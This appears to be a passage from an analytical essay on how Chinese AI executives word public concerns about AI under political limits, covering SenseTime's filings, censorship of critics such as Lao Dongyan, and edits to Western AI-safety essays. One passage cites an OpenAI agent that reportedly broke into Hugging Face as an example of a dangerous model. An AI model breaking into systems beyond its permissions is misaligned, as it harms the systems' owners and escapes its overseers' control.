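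Elsewhere, the chapter describes the Chinese government mainly as a customer that pays late. SenseTime wrote that a significant portion of its revenue came from the public sector and that city administrators had diverted money to fighting Covid-19. In June 2021 its smart-city customers owed it about 2.16 billion yuan after provisions for bad debts, more than twice what all its other customers owed. The company also warned that officials could withdraw subsidies or issue stricter data rules. Evidently, SenseTime could describe the state as a source of risk as long as the risk was to the company's own finances.

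Megvii and SenseTime both warned of flaws or misuse, "whether actual or perceived", in almost the same sentence two years apart. The sentence was probably legal boilerplate and is weak evidence of what either founder believed. Both companies wrote before the 2023 rule against disparaging Chinese policy in listing documents, so that rule can't explain the wording. SenseTime's passage on misuse doesn't use Megvii's phrase "mass surveillance", which had by then become an American accusation. Repeating it might have looked like an admission.

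SenseTime has since built a much larger ethics system. Its sustainability report for 2025 describes a five-level risk scale and a committee that includes outside experts. The top level covers products that break the law or the company's own principles, which SenseTime says it redesigns or abandons. Products that directly affect individual rights or public safety are one level lower and need strict review throughout development. A police face-matching system would seem to belong at this second level, but the report's account of the scale gives no examples.

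A table in the same report lists technology ethics and privacy as concerns of SenseTime's users, and greenhouse gases, waste, energy, water and climate change as concerns of "government and regulators". This may reflect a reporting template more than a political decision, but it is odd for a company that has sold so much image recognition to cities.

SenseTime also has written rules on what its employees may say to outsiders. According to the report, these "define boundaries for technology communication" to stop misleading information from spreading. Many companies have such rules, and SenseTime doesn't say whether these cover police contracts. But an employer can use rules like these to keep employees from speaking publicly, before government censors are involved. In the chairman's message, Xu Li wrote that AI should develop in a "safe, reliable, and controllable direction", which is very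 close to Xi's phrase.

### What happened to Lao Dongyan

In an essay on WeChat on 31 October 2019, Lao Dongyan, a professor of criminal law at Tsinghua University, attacked Beijing's plan to scan subway passengers' faces. In Jeffrey Ding's English translation, *The hidden worries of facial recognition technology* (Lao 2019), she wrote that the checks treated every passenger as a danger to public safety, which reversed the presumption of innocence. She objected that Beijing had held a hearing before changing subway fares but not before planning to scan faces, and that the operator had not shown what law allowed it to sort passengers or published its criteria. Lao doubted that the system would save time and argued that efficiency would not justify it even if it did. She asked the legislature's standing committee to review whether the plan was legitimate.

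Lao also criticised the companies. She had learned at a lecture that some of them deliberately kept a low profile so that facial recognition could spread without public debate. Someone from the media at the same lecture said she was worried about businesses abusing her data, but not about the police. Lao took the opposite view. She wrote that she would at most lose money if a company misused her data, but could lose her family, her freedom or her life if public authorities did.

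Lao was not the only critic of facial recognition in 2019. The same week, a commentary on the state-run site Guangming.com compared the technology to the ancient punishment of tattooing criminals. The reported deletions of Lao's writing came in 2022. In May, censors removed her post about surveillance under China's zero-Covid policy, according to Radio Free Asia's *Chinese censors delete post hitting out at mass, high-tech pandemic surveillance*. Two days later she posted again, asking the highest judicial authorities to pay attention to the risk. In September, a month before a party congress, everything on her Weibo account disappeared, but Stella Chen of the South China Morning Post could not establish how or why.

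The best-documented penalty came in the summer of 2024, after Lao criticized a proposal by the CAC and the police ministry for a national online identity. Users would register with a government database and log in to many services with a single ID. Lao compared the system to the health apps that had restricted people's movements during the pandemic and warned that going online could become "a privilege that requires permission to enjoy". According to Biometric Update's *China censors online criticism of digital ID plan*, nationalist users attacked her, and Weibo removed the post and muted her account, which had 800,000 followers, for 90 days.

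USALI's *This Week in Asian Law* (2024), a bulletin from a law institute in New York, reported that censors also deleted critiques by two other professors, Huang Yusheng of Tsinghua and Shen Kui of Peking University, and that Weibo banned Huang permanently. Freedom House's *Former aid to New York governor arrested, Released journalist detained again* (2024) counted more than eight critical articles that disappeared. On 27 August the authorities said that people could still use the internet without the new ID. Freedom House called this a concession, but it gave the critics little more than reassurance, since the draft had already described the ID as optional.

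Lao's case shows that the subject is sensitive, but because she is an academic, it doesn't show how the authorities would treat an executive. An executive has more to lose but better private access to officials. The 2024 case is also only partly about AI. The pilot scheme checked users' faces, but Lao's main objection was to the government controlling who could go online.

Unwritten criticism of surveillance can also attract police attention. Wang writes that onlookers saw police questioning a man who had dressed as a surveillance camera for a Halloween parade in Shanghai in 2023. Outsiders did not learn what happened to him afterwards.

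### What Chinese editors leave out of foreign essays

Media coverage of foreign writing about AI also shows the limit. For *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), Calvin Duff collected 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed four Western essays. Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical who reads Chinese, did the work for a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute.

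All four essays predict superintelligent AI within a few years. In "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the United States should keep its lead through a huge government project. "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states deter one another from building superintelligent AI. "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a race between America and China. Dario Amodei, whose later call for a slowdown Eric Xu declined to support, published "The Adolescence of Technology" in January 2026. That essay lists the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) among the dangers of powerful AI.

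Duff found six Chinese articles on "Superintelligence Strategy", 13 on "Situational Awareness" and more than 20 on each of the others. Most of the articles had between 1,000 and 100,000 views. The essays appeared to be freely accessible in China, and 85 percent of the sources took a neutral position on them. The state-owned news site The Paper covered two of the essays. One popular WeChat account, AI Era, called Amodei "gentle and elegant", although he has lobbied hard to keep advanced chips out of China.

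Only 43 percent of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, which Duff calls a central theme of all four essays. The share was 60 percent for "AI 2027" and 18 percent for Amodei's essay. That is about a dozen articles and about four, out of a little over 20 each, so a few different editorial decisions would change the percentages a lot. The race is also the plot of "AI 2027" and hard to leave out of a summary, while a writer can cover most of the dangers Amodei describes without mentioning China.

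The individual edits are more revealing than the percentages. A Chinese headhunting firm translated Amodei's essay and replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". Another outlet wrote of "misuse for seizing power" in general terms where Amodei had written about the Chinese government. AI Era published a timeline of "AI 2027" that left out the events involving China. The financial news provider Wall Street News translated nearly all of Amodei's essay, including his general discussion of how authoritarian governments might misuse AI, but dropped the paragraph that singled out the CCP as a threat.

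Chinese readers could therefore learn from a mainstream site that a government might use AI to oppress people, as long as the site didn't say that the Chinese government might do so. SenseTime's prospectus, which refers to European police, follows the same pattern. An executive could probably repeat the general warning too, particularly with a foreign example.

This evidence is limited. Duff studied media outlets, not executives, who may face stricter or looser restrictions. The 43 percent figure also covers only mentions of national rivalry, which is different from criticising Chinese surveillance. Duff thinks most of the omissions were choices by individual writers or editors, since the original essays remained available and some outlets did discuss China directly. Readers of technology news may prefer technology to geopolitics, which could explain why a short summary leaves out politics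 but does not explain well why a near-complete translation lacks one paragraph.

Duff concluded in May 2026 that China had no coherent state narrative about transformative AI. *Qiushi* has since published its warning of an intelligence explosion, so that conclusion may already be out of date. The cuts to passages about the CCP concern a topic that has been sensitive for much longer.

### Privacy as the permitted complaint

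Suppliers do discuss privacy, a harm close to surveillance. Fu Yingbo of Megvii told a conference that AI had made life safer and more convenient but had also brought challenges "such as privacy protection", according to Megvii. SenseTime's prospectus explained that people could sue the company if it processed their personal information without consent. In both cases, the problem described is one a company can address with an ethics committee or better data protection, and it doesn't involve the police.

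Executives can safely complain about companies and criminals because the state presents itself as the remedy. Officials defended the online ID by arguing that a government database would stop private companies from collecting too much data. An executive who complains about apps that collect too much may therefore help justify a system that moves the same data to the police ministry and the CAC. Lao warned in 2019 that the distinction between company and government data matters less than it seems to, because the Chinese government also controls whatever data companies hold.

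Privacy is a real problem, and people lose money when companies leak their data. An executive who raises it isn't necessarily avoiding something else. But "privacy" has a narrower meaning in these statements than in Lao's essay, where the main threat is the state.

### Executives who came closer to the state

One serving executive criticised a state policy that relied heavily on digital surveillance, but not the surveillance itself. James Liang, chairman of the travel company Trip.com, objected to China's lockdowns in May 2022, the same month censors deleted Lao's post about pandemic monitoring. A Tsinghua professor had claimed that the Covid policy added ten days to average life expectancy. Liang estimated that each month of lockdown would subtract four days, so a few months would cancel the gain. Fortune (2022) reported that Liang's post quickly disappeared, and Weibo suspended his account.

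Liang's case involved neither AI nor the police, and he had an obvious business reason to speak because lockdowns were ruinous for a travel company. But the case shows that a chairman who cites figures and keeps a moderate tone can still lose an account for questioning a policy on which the leadership has staked its reputation. Fortune described executives like him as increasingly rare. Others had stopped posting on Weibo or made their accounts private.

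Among the suppliers' statements about AI, Megvii's 2019 sentence about mass surveillance comes closest to addressing state surveillance. An executive may have gone further in remarks that censors removed. State surveillance is best classed as off-limits because criticism of it has led to deletions and suspensions. The people punished were professors, so the limit for executives is inferred from those cases and from the suppliers' careful wording.

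Commercial incentives could explain much of that wording even without censorship, since a supplier in any country is unlikely to accuse its main customers of abuse. Biometric Update reported that Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Stanford University, told the Financial Times that Western investors might want SenseTime to renounce software that detects ethnicity, but that the company could lose contracts in China if it did.

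A better test would be companies with no police customers, such as Game Science, the games studio whose founder spoke alongside Chen Deli at Wuzhen. Freedom House reported that when the studio's *Black Myth: Wukong* came out in August 2024, the game's publisher sent influencers abroad a note asking them not to discuss government policy, feminism or Covid-19. The note did not mention surveillance, and publishers everywhere dislike controversy at a launch. But the publisher made the request even though no government contract was at stake.

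## How executives word their concerns: the cases compared

Whether an executive can safely mention a danger can depend on how they word it. The last column of this table gives the best evidence that a limit exists, which in most cases is weaker than the evidence for what executives can say.

| Theme | Tolerated form | Form that executives avoid or that brought punishment | Evidence for the limit |
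|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes and fraud | Criminals copy faces and voices for money, and the law should stop them | Fakes of Chinese leaders; fakes made for the state | Avoidance only |
| Content security | Compliance is costly and models make mistakes | Models should be free to discuss a forbidden subject | Written rule for products; avoidance by executives |
| Job losses | AI will replace many jobs, and companies must prepare | The state's push to spread AI is to blame; workers should organise | Avoidance by executives; suppression of labour activists |
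| Loss of control | Agents misbehave, people must stay in control, countries should cooperate | Our next model could kill people, so we should stop | Avoidance only, possibly for commercial reasons |
| The United States | American hacking, chip controls and secrecy harm China | China should join a slowdown that Americans propose | Avoidance, after criticism from the foreign ministry |
| Regulation | A rule should be clearer, gentler or later | Regulators protect themselves at everyone else's expense | Suspension of Ant's share sale after Ma's speech, with the cause unproven |
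| Military AI | American accusations are false; our products are for civilians | The Chinese army's use of AI is dangerous | Written rule; penalties for people who ran social media accounts |
| State surveillance | Companies must protect privacy; unnamed "third parties" may misuse AI | Chinese police or censors misuse AI | Deletions and suspensions of professors' accounts; avoidance by executives |

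In six of the eight rows, the riskier form involves the Chinese state as a culprit, a target or the maker of a bad policy. The exceptions are loss of control and the American slowdown, where the statement executives avoid would mainly delay their own companies and cost them money.

### Seven wording devices

Executives keep to the tolerated forms with a small number of wording devices, and often combine several in one sentence.

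One way executives word their concerns is to borrow official phrases. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for "a symphony of international cooperation" on AI instead of a solo performance by one country, according to Global Times' *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026). Tang Jie's request for safety for "not just one country, but for all the world" resembles Xi's wording, whether or not he had Xi in mind. An official who objected to Tang's request would seem to be objecting to Xi. Jack Ma also quoted Xi, but lost this protection because he used the quotation to criticize Xi's own regulators.

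Executives also blame culprits whom the state already opposes, or blame nobody. An open letter signed by Unitree about armed robots warned of "untrustworthy people". Blaming foreign governments or "technology" also avoids offending the state.

Asking for a rule makes a complaint sound like support for the authorities. Lei Jun called face-swapping a "disaster zone" of infringement, a harsh description of something the state is supposed to police. But he was asking the legislature for a new law, so the description served as an argument for giving the state more power.

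When executives mention risk alongside development, they show that they don't want to stop developing AI. Tang's letter to Zhipu's staff listed "extreme safety governance" beside long tasks, autonomous agents and models that train themselves, according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026). Concerns worded this way can still be substantive. Tang also singled out mechanistic interpretability, the study of the logic behind a model's decisions, as a major direction for safety research.

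Hedging with "maybe" makes it easier for a speaker to withdraw a claim later. In English translation, for example, Eric Xu says that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace". The fuller Chinese transcript lacks the "may", so translators may have added some of the caution that foreign readers notice.

Executives who speak about humanity as a whole avoid discussing China. Chen Deli, for example, wanted technology companies to become "guardians of humanity", a role that involves no particular country, ministry or law.

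Finally, a company can put its warning in a technical paper. DeepSeek's engineers wrote "Agent execution is untrustworthy" in a list of requirements for a computing platform. Few people outside the field will read that far into a paper, and those who do will expect it to describe faults.

But a dry style doesn't protect an author who challenges the state. In March 2022 Shen Jianguang, chief economist of the online retailer JD.com, argued in a WeChat post that China's surprisingly strong economic data contained several contradictions. Tencent removed the post, according to The Star's *Reports questioning strong China growth deleted from WeChat* (2022). Shen wasn't writing about AI, but he was a senior company representative writing as a specialist. He disputed official figures, whereas DeepSeek's engineers criticised only their own machines.

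### One concern in three versions

The following statements are invented, and no executive is known to have made them. All three express the concern that AI makes mass impersonation cheap. The words in bold change how risky each statement is to make.

Safe:

> **Criminals** can now use AI to copy thousands of faces and voices at almost no cost. **I suggest that the country speed up legislation**, so that the technology can develop in a healthy way.

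Uncertain:

> AI lets anyone run ten thousand accounts that pass for real people. Our industry can't reliably detect them, and the public may soon stop believing what it reads, **even official announcements**.

Dangerous:

> AI lets governments, **including ours**, run ten thousand accounts that pass for ordinary citizens. **People have a right to know when the state is speaking to them.**

The statement about criminals is similar to Lei's proposal and could go straight to the legislature. It has an acceptable culprit, a request for a rule and a reassurance about development.

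The statement about public trust is harder to classify. The minister of state security has himself warned about swarms of automated accounts, and the admission that detection doesn't work is a technical one. But the phrase "even official announcements" suggests that people could come to doubt what the state tells them. An executive could make the sentence safer by adding that hostile forces are behind the accounts. Without that, it might be acceptable in a specialist seminar but get the executive into trouble if it appeared in a viral video.

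In the dangerous statement, the speaker accuses the Chinese state of impersonation with the words "including ours", then asks it to account for itself in the sentence about rights. We infer the danger from executives' silence and from what happened to professors who criticised surveillance.

Small edits would change the result again, even though the technical claim stays almost the same in every version. A state newspaper might print the statement if it said "such as America's" instead of "including ours" and left out the sentence about rights. "Governments" alone would probably be acceptable too, since mainland outlets have published Dario Amodei's general warnings about authoritarian misuse of AI while cutting his references to the Chinese Communist Party.

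### State conferences, industry events and foreign audiences

Executives can deliver bad news at a state conference, even though the setting encourages politeness. According to the Geopolitechs transcript, Wang Xingxing of Unitree thanked Hangzhou for its support at Wuzhen. In the same session, Chen Deli predicted the end of most jobs. Speaking at an official event may even offer some protection, because the organisers chose the speakers and share responsibility for the event.

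Speakers at Chinese industry events can compare China with the United States more freely. On 10 January 2026 Tsinghua University and Zhipu held the AGI-Next summit in Beijing. The speakers included Tang, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot, Lin Junyang of Alibaba and Yao Shunyu of Tencent, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. Speakers warned that the gap between Chinese models and the best closed American ones was still wide and could grow, as Du (2026) reported in *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits*. A well-known technology account then published a transcript. Chinese executives can evidently admit in public, to a domestic audience, that China is behind.

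Zhang Hongjiang, a retired executive, made the boldest recent statement to a foreign audience. He is a former chief executive of the software company Kingsoft, and is now an investment partner at a Chinese venture capital firm and founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI. In an interview at a forum in Singapore in September 2026, he said developers should put more energy into testing models and less into expanding their abilities. Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* quotes him as saying, "National interests must yield in the face of risks to humanity's future survival."

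Zhang used some of the same devices as serving executives. His example of a dangerous model was American (the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face), and his remedy was cross-border supervision. But he also accepted the objection that if one country pauses, another may catch up, and said that zero-sum thinking was still wrong for AI. He also warned that controlling AI is harder than regulating nuclear power, because nuclear tests and facilities leave physical traces that outsiders can check, whereas AI models are software and harder to track.

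Speaking in Singapore probably doesn't explain his frankness. Yicai, the outlet that interviewed him, is Chinese, and the professor Zeng Yi had already made a similar case in *People's Daily* for going more slowly. Officials in Beijing can also read what executives say abroad. Foreign audiences may simply ask more about humanity and cooperation, and Chinese audiences more about chips and competitors.

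### What Liang Wenfeng reportedly told investors

Leaked transcripts of a DeepSeek investor meeting allow a rare comparison of public and private speech. The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke to prospective investors for nearly four hours in May 2026. The transcripts went viral on mainland social media in July, as Feng (2026) reported in *Low profile, high AI ambition*. DeepSeek has not confirmed that they are authentic.

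Bloomberg could not verify the text either. In *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, Fan and Li (2026) reported that DeepSeek had suspended a second round of fundraising, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his remarks. His frustration would fit a genuine leak, but a distorted account could have annoyed him just as much.

The wording is unreliable in places. In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, a translation of selected questions and answers, Liang compares an "office" target with an "MIS" target for coding agents. These terms would make more sense as software transcription errors for Opus and Mythos, two Anthropic models.

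The meeting was closed but hardly secret. Liu (2026) reported in *DeepSeek's financing insider information exposed*, published a month before the transcript spread, that more than a hundred institutions were involved in the financing. Fan and Li noted that the eventual backers included a state AI investment fund, though it is not clear whether anyone from the fund attended. In the Chinese text that circulated, the host asks listeners not to pass on sensitive details such as the number of chips. Liang therefore had reason to expect that his words might spread, and perhaps that officials would hear them.

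Liang was most clearly more open than DeepSeek is in public when he spoke about chips. He reportedly said that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips. He added that larger internet companies needed Huawei's chips more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. It is unclear from the remark whose rules those chips would break. A year earlier, DeepSeek did not answer when Reuters asked about its Nvidia chips.

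At least one Chinese outlet seems to have been careful with those details. *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng's Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point* (Wu, 2026) translates Tencent Tech's edited version of the transcript. The section on domestic chips includes Liang's estimate that "Four Huawei cards equal one NVIDIA card", but leaves out the noncompliant chips and the figure of 16,000. Tencent had just invested in DeepSeek, so it had a financial reason to omit anything that might bring sanctions, whatever Chinese censors thought.

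Liang was also blunter about the state than speakers at public events tend to be. "The government won't give me a single cent," he says in The Low Down's translation. He was explaining why a company with a lofty mission still has to earn money, not protesting, and ChinaTalk advises against taking the line literally.

In these examples, executives talked more about harm to society in official settings than in private. Liang told investors that an AI able to keep learning on the job "could replace everyone under heaven", in Wu's translation, but he was describing an ability that AI still lacked. Chen had made a similar prediction at Wuzhen as a warning about shocks to society. Liang also called hallucination a product problem and not a priority, whereas Liu Qingfeng of iFlytek had described it to the legislature as a threat to public trust and proposed measures against it.

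ChinaTalk found that the dangers of artificial general intelligence never came up in the four hours. None of the 13 questions The Low Down printed is about them. Liang often spoke of "restraint", but he meant taking less profit and pursuing fewer projects, not building models more slowly. The circulated text also appears to contain nothing about police surveillance, censorship or the army.

These omissions don't show what Liang believes. Many of the investors' questions were about the technical path to general intelligence, but a founder who is raising money has little reason to bring up its dangers unasked. The comparison with Chen is also imperfect because the speakers differ as well as the settings. Digital Today reported in April that Chen had become DeepSeek's public face, while Liang rarely appeared. A better comparison is with Liang's own 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*,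 in which the interviewers called DeepSeek the only major Chinese start-up to have given up wanting "it all". Two years later, when asked to balance research against the capital markets, he reportedly said "we want it all", a change that concerned money rather than politics.

### Politics or ordinary corporate caution

Executives in every country hedge, stress benefits and avoid insulting their customers. So an executive's wording is good evidence of political limits only if commercial caution can't explain it equally well.

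Hedging fails that test, because Liang hedged constantly in the closed meeting, even on technical forecasts with no political content. He said, in The Low Down's translation, that AI research "may become non-linear". Speaking for humanity is not much better evidence, because he also told investors that his work was "useful for humanity", and American founders say the same. American laboratories also made it normal to disclose risks in technical documents, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang says as readily as any Chinese chairman that safety and speed are compatible.

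Some official phrases are habit, so they may not be the stronger evidence they appear to be. In the leaked transcript, Liang says DeepSeek makes decisions by "seeking truth from facts", an old party slogan, and ChinaTalk noticed that he used "historic mission" when discussing chips. People who grew up with this vocabulary may use it without thinking about censors. A company that repeats Xi's current formula on AI in a published report, as SenseTime did, is more likely to be doing so deliberately. Even so, companies also invoke foreign leaders. Alibaba, for example, accused whoever leaked the White House memo of trying to undermine Donald Trump's trade deal.

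Executives abroad also commonly ask for rules, and Amodei has proposed principles for American legislation. Chinese companies are more unusual in how differently they treat the American and Chinese governments. Alibaba called a White House accusation "complete nonsense" and sued the Pentagon, but no Chinese AI company is known to have answered a Chinese ministry in that way. Most companies are more careful with the government that licenses them, so some of this difference would exist without censorship. But Ma's experience suggests that open disagreement has unusually serious consequences in China.

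The choice of whom to blame fits political limits best, because people with quite different commercial interests had trouble, or avoided it, over this same choice. Commercial interest might explain why a camera supplier would avoid accusing the police, who are its customers, but it can't explain why news editors cut mentions of the party from Amodei's essay or why censors deleted posts by professors who had nothing to sell. Shen's deleted post also fits political limits, since an online retailer doesn't depend on selling to the statistics bureau.

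By contrast, executives seem to stay silent about slowing down mostly for commercial reasons. Zhang and Zeng face the same censorship as serving executives, yet both have argued publicly for putting safety ahead of speed, and Chinese outlets printed their remarks. Unlike those executives, neither has to justify a delayed model to shareholders. Politics may still make it harder for a founder to agree with Amodei in particular.

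Zhang is an imperfect example because he left Kingsoft years before current AI models existed and still invests in technology companies. It would be a better test if a current executive were to leave a model developer and keep speaking in public. If that person soon began to warn of human extinction but still said nothing about police cameras, the earlier silence about extinction was probably for commercial reasons and the silence about cameras for political ones.
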